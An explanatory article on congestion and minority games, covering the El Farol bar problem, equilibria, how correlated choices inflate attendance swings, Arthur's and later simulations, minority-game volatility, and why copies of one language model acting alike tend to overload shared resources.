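# AI agents in minority games and congestion games

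## Why being predictable costs something when capacity is limited

In congestion games and minority games, an option gets worse as more players choose it. Both are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists, computer scientists and physicists use them to study traffic, network routing, shared fisheries and financial markets, and researchers have recently started running them with AI agents in place of people. One company's model can make decisions for many users at once, and agents that reason alike tend to choose the same option, which makes it worse for all of them.

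In the standard example, from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come. (Most later authors count 60 itself as comfortable, and the calculations below follow that convention.) The people can't talk to each other beforehand, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect a small crowd and otherwise stays home.

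Suppose all 100 people use the same forecasting rule. In Arthur's sample history, 35 people came last week, so if the rule is "the same as last week", everyone expects 35 and all 100 go. The next week everyone expects 100 and stays home, and the week after that everyone expects 0 and goes again. Other rules from Arthur's list do no better. "The same as two weeks ago" gives 22 and fills the bar, while "the same as five weeks ago" gives 76 and empties it. A more sophisticated shared rule wouldn't help either, because everyone would still go when it predicted a low turnout and stay home when it predicted a high one.

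A shared forecast can defeat itself even when it is expressed as a probability. Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, score going to an uncrowded bar as +1, going to a crowded one as −1 and staying home as 0. If everyone puts the chance of an uncrowded bar below one half, nobody goes and the bar is certain to be uncrowded. If everyone puts it above one half, everyone goes and the bar is certain to be crowded. They call this a self-negating prophecy, a term they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, concludes that if attendance ever settles down, it must be because people continue to differ from one another.

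Sharing a forecast does this damage only when most people act on it. If only five of the hundred act on a good forecast, those five do well because their visits barely change the total.

### Equilibria that identical players cannot reach

In an anti-coordination game, players gain by choosing differently from one another, as when two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge and one should go while the other waits. In a congestion game, the payoff from an option depends on how many players choose it. Deciding whether to go to the bar is both kinds of game. In this example, the bar's capacity, C, is 60 people per round, and the number of players, N, is 100. An overload is a round in which more than C players turn up.

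A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy picks each action with a stated probability, such as "go with probability 0.6". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The bar's equilibria in pure strategies are the arrangements in which exactly 60 people go. Those 60 enjoy themselves and have no reason to leave, and if one of the other 40 joined them, the bar would become crowded and the newcomer would regret going. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, counts N!/(C!(N−C)!) of these equilibria, which is about 1.4 × 10²⁸ for 100 people and 60 places. On the scoring that Farago and colleagues use, each yields a total of 60 points a week, the most available, but it is unfair because the same 40 people stay home every week.

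It is hard for the players to settle on one of these equilibria because each needs 60 people to do one thing and 40 to do another, and nothing in the game determines who belongs to which group. If identical players see the same information and follow the same deterministic rule, they all choose the same action. They need symmetry breaking, which is anything that lets identical agents take different actions, such as a private random number, a name, or an assigned turn. At the one-lane bridge, letting whoever arrived first go is enough, although arriving first has nothing to do with how much either driver wants to cross.

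The bar problem is easy to solve when people can be identified by name. A rota that gives each person three weeks out of five fills exactly 60 places every week and treats everyone alike. It works even though each person's attendance is completely predictable. Predictability causes problems when the same information predicts the same action for everybody.

Without names, players have to randomise. Whitehead proves that the bar game has exactly one equilibrium in which every player uses the same mixed strategy. Write G for the value of a good evening, S for staying home and B for a crowded evening, with G > S > B. The equilibrium probability p is the one that leaves each player indifferent between going and staying:

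Pr(at most C−1 of the other N−1 players go) = (S−B)/(G−B)

The probability of attending, p, therefore depends on how bad a crowded evening is, as well as on the number of seats. *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment* (Bell, 1999) uses payoffs of roughly 2.02 for a good evening, 1.02 for staying home and 0 for a crowded evening, which put p at 0.6. If a crowded evening hurts three times as much as a good one pleases, p drops to about 0.57.

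This equilibrium is fair, but it makes going worth no more to each player than staying home. For 100 people and 60 places, Farago and colleagues calculate a collective score of 0.5 at p = 0.6, compared with 60 for the pure equilibria. Everyone would do better by going slightly less often, and at p = 0.5 the score is 47.8. But each player could then gain by going more often, so p = 0.5 is not an equilibrium.

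The randomness also has to be private. If all 100 people decide by the same public coin flip, the bar is still either full or empty. In a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people who may not communicate learn that if exactly one of them sends a telegram, that person wins a billion dollars. If they reason identically and have no dice, either all of them send a telegram or none do, so nobody wins. With private dice, their best strategy is for each to send with probability 1/20, which results in exactly one telegram about 38% of the time.

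### The random benchmark

One baseline for experiments is a group of independent random agents who each use the resource with probability C/N. Mori and Johnson (2026) use this baseline for their language-model experiments in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They write that most earlier studies of language models in games used Nash equilibria, other models or human players for comparison instead. On average, the random agents' demand equals the capacity, but they still overload the resource fairly often. This happens in 7 out of 27 rounds (25.9%) with three agents and one place, in 5 out of 16 (31.25%) with four agents and two places, and in about 46% of rounds with 100 agents and 60 places.

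This random benchmark is a reference point rather than an optimum. Lowering p reduces overloads but leaves more places empty, while raising it may increase payoffs. In the version that Mori and Johnson use, staying away also counts as a win when the resource is overloaded. With three agents and one place, the expected number of winners is then 3p(1−p), which peaks at p = 1/2, where half of all rounds are overloads. Agents that overload the resource more often than the benchmark may therefore be pursuing their own payoffs sensibly.

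### What correlation does to attendance

Let xᵢ be 1 if player i goes and 0 otherwise, and suppose each player goes with probability p. Each xᵢ then has variance p(1−p). Attendance, K, is the sum of the xᵢ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different players. There are N(N−1) such pairs. If ρ is the pairwise correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two players' choices move together over rounds, each pair contributes ρp(1−p). Hence, as Mori and Johnson derive:

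Var(K) = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

If correlations differ between pairs, ρ is their average.

For 100 people with p = 0.6 and no correlation, the variance is 24 and the standard deviation is about 4.9. In a typical week, between 55 and 65 people attend. With ρ = 0.1, which would be hard to notice by watching any two of them, the bracket becomes 10.9, the variance 261.6 and the standard deviation about 16.2. Typical weekly attendance then ranges from 44 to 76.

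A larger population makes this worse, because correlated errors don't cancel as independent ones do. With 10,000 people and 6,000 places, the standard deviation is 49 people, or about 0.5% of the population, when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.1, it is about 1,550 people, or 15.5%, and adding more people barely changes that percentage. Under the rota, one person's presence makes everyone else's a little less likely, and this slightly negative correlation (an average ρ of −1/99) removes the variation altogether.

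Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation raises the chance of overload. This is true in small groups. If four agents compete for two places, overloads occur in 31.25% of rounds when each agent flips a separate fair coin and in 50% when all follow the same one. With 100 people, correlation mainly makes overloads larger. If average attendance stays at 60 and the weekly figures follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a little under half of all weeks are overloaded whether ρ is 0 or 0.1, but the typical overload grows from about 4 people too many to about 13.

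Minority games use a different bookkeeping. In a minority game an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less chosen side win. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, counts the sides as +1 and −1 and adds them up, so that the net vote, A, is zero when the sides balance. The gap between +1 and −1 is twice the gap between 1 and 0, which makes every variance four times as large. For one fair coin that gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the arithmetic by which *Minority Games* (2008) arrives at the coin-toss value. When both sides are equally likely, the volatility, which is the variance of the net vote divided by the number of players, is therefore

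σ²/N = 1 + (N−1)ρ

Players who choose independently by coin flip would produce a volatility of 1. A lower value means the players are coordinating better than chance, and a higher value means they are doing worse. For an odd N, the lowest possible value is 1/N, when the sides always differ by a single player, and the highest is N, when all players are on one side in every round. The formula can also be used to calculate the players' average correlation from the volatility. For example, if 101 balanced players show a volatility of 4, their average correlation is only 0.03.

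### A wrong average and wide swings

Variance measures how far attendance strays from its own average, and that average may itself be wrong. A fuller measure is the squared distance from capacity, averaged over rounds. Write m for average attendance and split the distance K − C into (K − m) + (m − C). After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, since K − m averages to zero. What remains is

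average of (K − C)² = (m − C)² + Var(K)

In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino use the left-hand side to judge how well the bar's customers cooperate. They write it as σ², the symbol Moro uses for variance around the average. The two quantities are equal only when average attendance equals the bar's capacity. The two terms on the right-hand side measure two different ways of failing.

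| What the 100 people do | Average attendance | Variance | Mean squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a rota of 60 a week | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Go with probability 0.6, independently | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Go with probability 0.6, with ρ = 0.1 | 60 | 262 | 262 |
| All obey one public coin that lands on "go" 60% of the time | 60 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Send the same 90 people every week | 90 | 0 | 900 |
| Go with probability 0.9, independently | 90 | 9 | 909 |

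The public coin is an extreme case of herding, in which agents move to the same side together more often than they would if they chose independently. The average looks fine, but almost no single week does. The last two rows show constant crowding instead. Most agents choose the same overused option round after round, so the average is wrong even though the numbers change little.

Similar reasoning can cause either failure. If everybody reacts to the same news, they herd. If everybody holds the same fixed opinion, such as that the bar is usually fine, they crowd it constantly, and their choices may show no correlation. The last row has ρ = 0, and in the row above it ρ is undefined because people's choices never vary. A low measured correlation is therefore weak evidence that a population is diverse, and a high overload rate alone doesn't show which failure is at work.

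Challet and colleagues regard getting the average attendance right as easy, since very simple automata can do it if their rules send them to the bar 60% of the time. For them, the real achievement would be to reduce the swings around that average. That is fair for agents whose rules already produce about the right attendance rate, but agents with their own biases about whether to go may get even the average wrong.

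### Language-model agents and their randomness

A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by other software, which puts the situation into the prompt, reads a decision such as "go" or "stay" from the reply, carries it out and reports the result in the next prompt. A copy is a separate run of the same model, with its own context and no shared memory. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

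Copies do have access to private randomness through sampling, and the temperature setting controls how strictly the program favours the likeliest next word. At zero it always takes the likeliest, so two copies with the same prompt should give the same answer. Higher settings spread the choice out, though often only slightly. If the decision comes down to one word and the model gives "go" a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, about one copy in a hundred stays home. Doubling the temperature only lowers the probability of "go" to about 91%, so with 100 copies, about 91 would still go to a bar with 60 places.

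An alternative is to randomise the action itself. Mori and Johnson did this in some of their runs by flipping the agent's final decision with probability 0.15, and found that it kept decisions more varied than temperature did. But a modest flip probability still leaves much of the correlation in place. If 100 agents all reach the same decision, and that decision is equally likely to be "go" or "stay", flipping each one independently with probability 0.15 lowers ρ from 1 to 0.49. On average, 85 agents then turn up when the shared decision is "go" and 15 when it is "stay", instead of 100 or none.

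## The El Farol bar

The customers in Arthur's simulation of the bar follow a fixed procedure with no private or public randomness, and they act differently only because Arthur gave them different forecasting rules. He wanted to model how people reason when a problem is too complicated or too vague for deduction. He observed that chess players look for familiar patterns, form a few hypotheses about what the opponent is doing, act on the most plausible one and drop it when it stops working. He called this inductive reasoning and designed the bar as a problem that deduction cannot solve.

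Deduction fails there partly because many forecasting models fit the same attendance figures, and a customer who doesn't know which models the others use can't work out which is right. Agreeing on one model wouldn't help either, because customers acting on a shared forecast would make it false. Arthur concluded that no correct model of expectations exists. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, points out that this is only true of forecasts that name a definite number. A forecast can also give a probability for each possible attendance. If those probabilities make going and staying home equally attractive, everyone can believe the forecast and randomise in a way that produces the predicted probabilities. These forecasts correspond to the game's mixed equilibria. They have limited practical use, because a customer who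 is indifferent between going and staying home has no particular reason to choose the exact probability of going that the forecast requires.

### How the simulation works

Arthur first wrote several dozen predictors, rules that forecast next week's attendance from recent figures. Some repeated the figure from an earlier week. Others took the average of the last four weeks, continued the trend of the last eight, or always predicted the same number, such as 67. He made many copies of each predictor and gave each agent a random set of, for instance, 6, 12 or 23, so two agents could have some of the same predictors.

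Each week, every agent consults whichever of its predictors has been the most accurate lately, which Arthur calls its active predictor. The agent goes if the forecast is below 60 and otherwise stays home. It then learns the real attendance and updates the scores of all its predictors, including the ones it didn't use. Zambrano, who worked from Arthur's original code, gives the scoring rule. If s is a predictor's latest forecast and y is the real attendance, then

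new error score = λ × old error score + (1 − λ) × |s − y|

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The lowest score wins. Old errors gradually fade, but a predictor with a good record can survive one bad week. Nothing in this procedure is random once Arthur has dealt the predictors and chosen a starting history.

Attendance kept fluctuating in these experiments, but its average always approached 60, whichever types of predictor Arthur used and however many he gave the agents. On average, 40% of the active predictors forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer. The predictors in each group kept changing, and Arthur compared them to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. Regular cycles soon disappeared. If several agents expect a crowd because there was one three weeks ago, they stay home and weaken the pattern they had noticed.

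### Why the average settles

A predictor becomes less accurate when too many agents act on similar forecasts. Arthur supposes that 70% of the active predictors forecast more than 60 people for a long time. Only about 30 people would then turn up each week. Predictors that forecast about 30 would earn the best scores, and agents who hold one would switch to it. Since 30 is below 60, those agents would start going to the bar, and attendance would rise. Whenever attendance stays on one side of 60 for long, the best-scoring predictors are ones that lead agents to push it back, even though no agent is trying to bring it to 60.

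Arthur thought it would be hard to make this argument exact. Zambrano did so using the fact that the scores measure absolute error. The median of a set of attendance figures, with half the weeks above it and half below, has the smallest average distance from them. If attendance is below 60 in most weeks, the best forecasts are also below 60, so people go to the bar. If it is above 60 in most weeks, the best forecasts are too, and people stay home. The forecasts stop pushing attendance up or down only when the median is 60.

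Zambrano also showed that the agents behave as if they were using a form of fictitious play, a standard learning rule in which players expect others to behave as they have in the past and choose the best reply. In Arthur's version, recent weeks count for more. Zambrano derived from this that the long-run median should be 60 and the mean within one person of it. When he ran Arthur's code for 10,000 simulated weeks, the median was exactly 60 and the mean was 59.07.

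Zambrano presents this as a match between the simulation and the game's mixed equilibria. Average attendance is similar in both, but attendance varies much more in the simulation. The standard deviation in his run was 12.8, whereas it can't exceed roughly 4.9 when 100 people randomise independently and average about 60. The mean squared difference between attendance and the bar's capacity works out at about 165, compared with 24 for the random benchmark. Arthur's agents, who study past attendance, therefore miss capacity by much more than agents who ignore past attendance. If Arthur's agents all attend about equally often, the variance in the run corresponds to an average pairwise correlation of only 0.06 between their decisions. Their predictors differ, but all of them use the same attendance figures.

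The agents also failed to exploit a pattern in attendance. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times in Zambrano's run, compared with about 5,000 if the weekly figures had been in random order, so crowded weeks tended to alternate with quiet ones. A newcomer who went only after crowded weeks would have chosen correctly almost four times out of five.

### How much of the result needs learning

Challet and colleagues argue that the correct average attendance is easy to reach by counting the possible predictors. A predictor assigns a number from 0 to 100 to every possible attendance history. About 60% of the forecasts from a predictor chosen at random from all possible ones will be below 60, so an agent who follows it goes about 60% of the time.

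This doesn't fully explain Arthur's result, because he chose his predictors by hand and wrote that many of them could lean towards high forecasts without changing the average. To see how far learning can correct such a lean, Challet and colleagues built a simpler model. Its agents know only whether attendance was above or below capacity in each of the last m weeks. Each agent has two fixed strategies, which list "go" or "stay" for every possible pattern. A strategy scores well for recommending the right action, even if the forecast behind it was far off. When 59 people come, a forecast of 5 is better than one of 61, because a customer who followed it would have gone to a bar with room.

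In the simulations, the bar had 60 places and the strategies produced "go" half the time, so 120 agents would have an average attendance of 60 without any learning. Agents with a two-week memory kept the average close to 60 for a range of population sizes around 120. This range shrank with longer memories, and outside it the average moved away from 60. Learning can therefore correct a biased set of strategies, but only if the bias is small enough.

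The swings in attendance are harder to control. With about 120 agents, those with short memories coordinated worse than agents who decided at random whether to go. Longer memories reduced the swings, but only up to a length that depends on the number of agents. This length can be calculated exactly from the theory of the minority game. A slight bias in the strategies, in either direction, also reduced the swings among short-memory agents.

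### Predictors that evolve

Arthur expected similar results even if agents could develop more intelligent predictors. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) tested this by giving each agent ten formulas for forecasting attendance. Each formula added a constant to a weighted sum of the attendance figures from up to ten past weeks. Before each decision, the agent made a randomly altered copy of every formula, compared all 20 on the last 12 weeks and kept the ten with the smallest squared errors. It repeated this ten times and then acted on the best formula.

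Fogel and colleagues ran 300 trials of 982 weeks each. After the first hundred weeks, attendance averaged 56.3, and in a typical trial its standard deviation was 17.6. No trial settled at 60, and tests for cycles, trends and chaos found nothing significant. They concluded that the evolving agents behaved fundamentally differently from Arthur's, producing large oscillations in attendance instead of stability.

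The contrast is smaller than that suggests, because attendance didn't settle in Arthur's simulation either, although its average did. In both cases attendance kept fluctuating around a level near the bar's capacity, so Arthur's expectation was broadly right. But the evolving agents did worse, with a mean squared miss of about 324 in the typical trial, almost twice that of Zambrano's run.

Evolution may not be the only cause, since Fogel and colleagues also changed the type of predictor and how agents scored it. Challet and colleagues object that a weighted sum of past attendance is systematically too high or too low unless its weights add up to one, which the experiment did not require. The agents also selected their formulas using the same 12 weeks of data, which may have made their forecasts more alike.

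### Customers who learn without forecasting

Whitehead's customers learn by reinforcement instead of forecasting. They follow a model that Ido Erev and Alvin Roth published in 1998, in which actions that have worked well become more likely. Whitehead explains it with an urn of coloured balls. Each week a customer draws a ball, goes to the bar if it is green or stays home if it is red, and puts it back. The customer then adds more balls of that colour, with the number depending on how good the evening was. As the urn fills up, each new ball matters less, so habits form quickly at first and then more slowly.

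Whitehead proved that this process converges with probability one to the pure equilibria, so the population splits into people who always go and people who almost never do. Regular visitors usually have a good time and come more often, while occasional visitors are usually disappointed and come less.

Regular visitors face a slightly smaller crowd than occasional visitors to the same bar, because customers don't add to the crowd they face. If total attendance averages 60, someone who goes 90% of the time faces an average of 59.1 other people, while someone who goes 30% of the time faces 59.7. The difference is tiny, but it always favours the person who already goes more often, so early luck can turn into a permanent habit.

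These customers can all start out identical, because their private draws are enough to separate them. In the long run each customer becomes completely predictable, and together they fill the bar correctly every week, which neither Arthur's agents nor the evolving ones managed. The arrangement is as unfair as any other pure equilibrium. The result also describes only the limit, and the sorting could take a long time.

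### Rational players who try to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games even perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match; otherwise player B wins.

If the prize is always a dollar and both players know this, each plays heads half the time and can correctly predict the other's probabilities. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall, so neither player knows how much the other values each outcome.

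If A predicts that B will play tails, A's best reply is to play tails for certain. If B predicts well, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict correctly only if at least one of them randomises, but a rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same. For example, if B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B's private values must make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. At any point in the game, past play could have led B to only a finite number of predictions, while B's values come from a continuous range, so the chance of an exact balance is zero.

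This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. For players who also value the future, Foster and Young show that good predictions would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again has probability zero. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions with positive probability. A small random amount, drawn once before play begins, changes each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff knows the result. The players see all past actions, learn only from them, and always choose what is best given their predictions.

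A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probabilities shrinks to zero. Under these assumptions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for any prior beliefs and any way of learning from past actions.

The theorem doesn't show that the bar's customers must remain unpredictable. The bar game has pure equilibria, in which everyone is easy to predict, and Whitehead's learners reach them. Foster and Young extend their result to all finite games when the random changes to payoffs follow a normal distribution, but for those games they claim only a positive probability of failure. Normally distributed changes can occasionally be large enough to turn any game into one that works like matching pennies, so the extension has little bearing on an ordinary bar. The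 proof also requires players to switch completely to whichever action is better, however slight its advantage, whereas Whitehead's learners change their probabilities gradually.

Average behaviour can also look orderly when no one can predict anyone else. In matching pennies, two players who use fictitious play choose heads and tails with the frequencies of the mixed equilibrium over the long run, though neither ever randomises. Zambrano likewise warns that a steady average at the bar doesn't mean the customers have learned to predict each other.

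### What the variety of predictors contributes

Arthur's result needs the predictors' forecasts to fall on both sides of 60 to at least a modest degree. If every predictor forecast fewer than 60, all 100 agents would go every week. Arthur also invited readers to consider the case where all agents have the same set of predictors. Under his rules, the agents would give the same predictors the same scores, choose the same one and all go or all stay home, unless they broke ties at random. A larger shared set wouldn't help, because after a failure everyone would switch to the same replacement. Copies of one language model with the same prompt start in much the same position.

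In *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market*, Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues varied the number of predictors each agent held. In their model, 100 agents competed for 60 places, using predictors drawn from a shared pool of 45. An agent with only one predictor has to keep using it even if it is bad. Attendance became steadier as agents received more predictors, up to about four each. Beyond that, the swings grew again because larger sets from the same pool have more predictors in common. As the agents' sets became nearly identical, attendance tended to cluster above and below 60 rather than near it. A bigger pool reduced the swings up to a limit, but the exact predictors mattered little as long as the pool contained several different types.

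Having more predictors therefore helps an agent replace a bad one, but it also makes the agents more alike. Arthur gave his agents 6, 12 or 23 predictors each, all more than the best number in this experiment. If his pool behaved similarly, this may partly explain why attendance fluctuated more with his agents than with independent random ones.

Dealing strategies at random also limits how bad a single week can be. The model that Challet and colleagues used has 100 agents, each with two strategies that prescribe "go" half the time. For any given pattern, about 25 agents have two strategies that prescribe "go", and about 25 have two that prescribe "stay". Only the other 50 have a choice, so attendance stays between about 25 and 75 whatever they learn. If all the agents had the same two strategies, attendance could be 0 or 100.

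Arthur's agents keep the predictors he gave them, so learning can't reduce the variety of their sets. Johnson and colleagues also describe a version in which agents return failing predictors to the pool and draw new ones. Several agents can then rely on the same successful predictor, which makes it stop working.

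## The minority game

Arthur picked his predictors by hand, so his simulations can't show how much variety a population needs. The minority game makes this measurable by giving players random strategies from a complete list. Challet and Zhang introduced it as a simplified bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). Physicists have since worked out much of its behaviour mathematically.

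### The rules

In each round, the N players each choose left or right, and everyone on the side with fewer players wins a point. Since N is odd, at most (N−1)/2 players can win, and fewer win when the split is more lopsided.

After each round, the players learn which side won but not by how much. They remember the winning side in each of the last m rounds, which gives 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that assigns a side to each history. There are 16 possible strategies for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5.

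Each player receives s random strategies before the game and keeps them throughout. After every round, the player gives a virtual point to each of its strategies that predicted the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round, it follows the strategy with the most virtual points, breaking ties at random.

With m = 1, only four strategies exist:

| Strategy | After a left win | After a right win |
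|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left |
| Always right | right | right |
| Repeat | left | right |
| Switch | right | left |

Suppose five players each hold two of these, and the game starts as if left had just won. An asterisk marks a choice that depended on a coin toss.

| Player's strategies | Round 1 (after left) | Round 2 (after right) | Round 3 (after left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, Always right | left* | right | left* |
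| Repeat, Always right | left* | right | right |
| Always left, Switch | left* | left | right |
| Repeat, Switch | right* | left | right |
| Always right, Switch | right | right* | right |
| **Winning side** | right, 2 players | left, 2 players | left, 1 player |

Round 3 goes badly because of round 1. Both rounds follow a left win, and right won round 1, so Always right and Switch each earned a point for recommending it. In round 3, four players follow one of those strategies and choose right. If the first player's coin had also landed on right, nobody would have won. After round 3, all four strategies have earned one point for their advice following a left win, so those points no longer favour either side.

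### Volatility and the number of histories

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 players with two strategies each, running 32 games of 10,000 rounds for every memory length m. Volatility is 1 when players choose by coin toss. Players with short memories did much worse than this. Volatility was lowest at m = 6, well below 1, and rose slowly back towards 1 at longer memory lengths.

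Savit and colleagues repeated this with populations from 11 to 1,001. To a good approximation, volatility depended on a single number:

α = 2^m / N

The ratio α is the number of possible histories per player. In the theory for very large populations with s = 2, the variance of the net vote per player is lowest at α ≈ 0.34. Below this value, in what physicists call the crowded phase, the variance grows as N² for a fixed memory, so the typical imbalance stays the same percentage of the population as more players join. Above it, the variance grows only as N, as it does for independent players.

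A population of 101 players with two strategies each would sit on the curve as follows:

| Memory (m) | α | Volatility | Typical distance of one side from half the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.079 | 2.1 to 4.2 | 7 to 10 players |
| 5 | 0.317 | below 1 | under 5 players |
| 6 | 0.634 | about 0.22 | 2.4 players |
| 10 | 10.1 | about 0.90 | 4.8 players |

The range for m = 3 comes from formulas in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, by Hart, Jefferies and colleagues. The values for m = 6 and m = 10 come from solving the large-population equations in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, by Challet and Marsili, so a real game with 101 players may differ slightly. For m = 5, Savit and colleagues report only that volatility was below the coin-toss level. Good and bad coordination differ only slightly in average pairwise correlation. By the variance identity, this correlation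 is about −0.008 at a volatility of 0.22 and 0.03 at a volatility of 4.

Savit and colleagues also checked whether the history helped players predict the winner. With m = 4, each side won half the time after any of the 16 histories, and no player did better than 50% in the long run. With m = 6 or more, some histories favoured one side, and some players won more than half their rounds. The standard measure of this predictability is H, the square of the average net vote after a given history, averaged over all histories. In theory, for an infinite population, H is exactly zero in the crowded phase and positive above the critical α.

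Physicists call this sharp change a phase transition. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, say the term isn't strictly correct because volatility doesn't fall to zero at its minimum. Their objection is fair for volatility in a finite population, but it doesn't affect the result about H.

### Why players with short memories crowd

Savit and colleagues explain the crowded phase by following a single history through the game. The first time it occurs, the players have no record by which to compare their strategies, so they split almost evenly. If the right-hand side wins, every strategy that chose it gains a point.

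As in the two-strategy model of the bar, only about half the players hold strategies that disagree about this history. When this history recurs, those players tend to follow the strategy that has just gained a point, and so choose right. Another quarter of the players would choose right anyway, so up to about 75% of all players choose right and left wins. The points are even again, and the third occurrence resembles the first. Since the surge involves a fixed share of the population, its variance grows as N².

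Longer memories weaken this cycle. A given history returns less often, and in the meantime the gap between the scores of a player's two strategies tends to grow, so one extra point is less likely to make the player switch.

### Crowds and anticrowds

Hart and Johnson calculate volatility by counting how many players follow each strategy. They call the followers of one strategy a crowd. Every strategy has an opposite that picks the other side for every history, and the followers of that opposite form the anticrowd. In the five-player game, Always left and Always right are opposites, and so are Repeat and Switch. A crowd of 12 and an anticrowd of 12 cancel out, while a crowd of 12 and an anticrowd of 2 move the net vote by 10.

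Strategies from different pairs, such as Always left and Repeat, agree on exactly half the histories, so over time their followers' choices are uncorrelated. With longer memories, some strategies from different pairs agree on more or fewer than half. But researchers can pick a subset of 2^(m+1) strategies in which any two from different pairs agree on exactly half, and a game played with only that subset has almost the same volatility as one played with the full list. For m = 8, this reduces the number of strategies from about 10⁷⁷ to 512.

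Each crowd and its anticrowd then behave like one large player taking a random walk. In every round they move the net vote up or down by the difference in their sizes, and the direction depends on the history. When steps are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their squares. So, adding over all pairs of opposite strategies,

σ²/N = (1/N) × Σ (crowd size − anticrowd size)²

For m = 3, there are 16 strategies in eight pairs of opposites, ranked by virtual points with K = 1 for the best. Each player has two random strategies and follows the higher-ranked one, which has rank K with probability (33 − 2K)/256. About 12 of the 101 players follow the best strategy. Its opposite always ranks last, and on average fewer than one player follows it. The difference between the shares of players following the two strategies in a pair is 30/256 for the first pair, 26/256 for the second,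 and so on down to 2/256. Putting these differences into the formula gives a volatility of 4.2. For short memories in general, the result is close to 1/(3α).

This calculation assumes that the players' strategies are evenly spread over the list. In an actual draw, some strategies are more common than others, so a strategy with a poor score can still have many followers. Hart and colleagues also calculated the case where the opposite of a popular strategy is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. This assumption halves the estimate to 2.1, and simulated runs mostly fall between the two values.

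Near the minimum, enough players are stuck with two poor strategies to form large anticrowds. In the simulations Hart and Johnson examined with m = 5, the opposite of the most popular strategy tended to be popular as well. With m = 10, the subset has 2,048 strategies, and 101 players hold at most 202 of them. Most strategies in use have one follower and no anticrowd. The players' steps are then almost independent, so volatility rises back towards 1.

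### More strategies and identical players

When each player has more strategies, each is less likely to have only bad ones, so the anticrowds shrink. Challet and Zhang found that in a population of 1,001 players with m = 5, the average player tended to win less as s rose from 2 to 9. They also noticed that players who switched strategies more often generally did worse. Johnson and colleagues found that large sets of predictors did similar harm in the bar problem.

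Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, calculate that each additional strategy per player raises the critical α by about 0.5. A population with a given memory can therefore enter the crowded phase because its players consider more strategies. As long as some histories favour one side, a player has a reason to look for more strategies that exploit them. If everyone does so, the advantage disappears and the total number of points falls. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own interests overuse a shared resource.

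Challet and Zhang also tested what happens when successful players multiply. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst player with a copy of the best, which had the same strategies but virtual scores of zero. When one of the copy's strategies could also change at random, the fluctuations shrank over time. When copying was exact, all the players were eventually copies of one player, and Challet and Zhang report "tremendous waste". The copies could still differ for a while because their scores had started at different times. The waste therefore came from the loss of variety, since copying the best player had helped as long as some variety remained.

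### Firm preferences and random choice

Players in the crowded phase do badly because many of them switch strategies at the same moment, often over a one-point difference in score. They do better if they are slower to switch, for example because each player starts with a large lead for one of its strategies. *Minority Games* describes lower volatility when these leads are larger, even with the same strategy tables. The tables are random, so players start with different favourites, and the leads keep them from abandoning those favourites after a single bad round.

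Starting scores make no difference in the long run above the critical α, but in the crowded phase the same population can reach different outcomes depending on its starting scores. Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000), in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, also found that the results depend crucially on initial conditions.

The thermal game of their title makes the choice of strategy partly random. Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999), in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, let a player follow a strategy with a probability proportional to

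e^(score / T)

where T is called the temperature. At T = 0 the player always follows its best strategy, as in the original game. At higher temperatures it sometimes follows the other one, and at infinite temperature it ignores the scores. The players in this version also choose how much to bid, but its volatility curve has the same shape.

Cavagna and colleagues tested 100 players in the crowded phase, at the equivalent of α = 0.1. A little randomness reduced volatility, and volatility was below the coin-toss level over a more than hundredfold range of T. Players with some randomness did better than both the original players and coin-tossers because they still followed the scores on average but no longer all reacted to the same small change. Above the critical α, the added randomness did not help.

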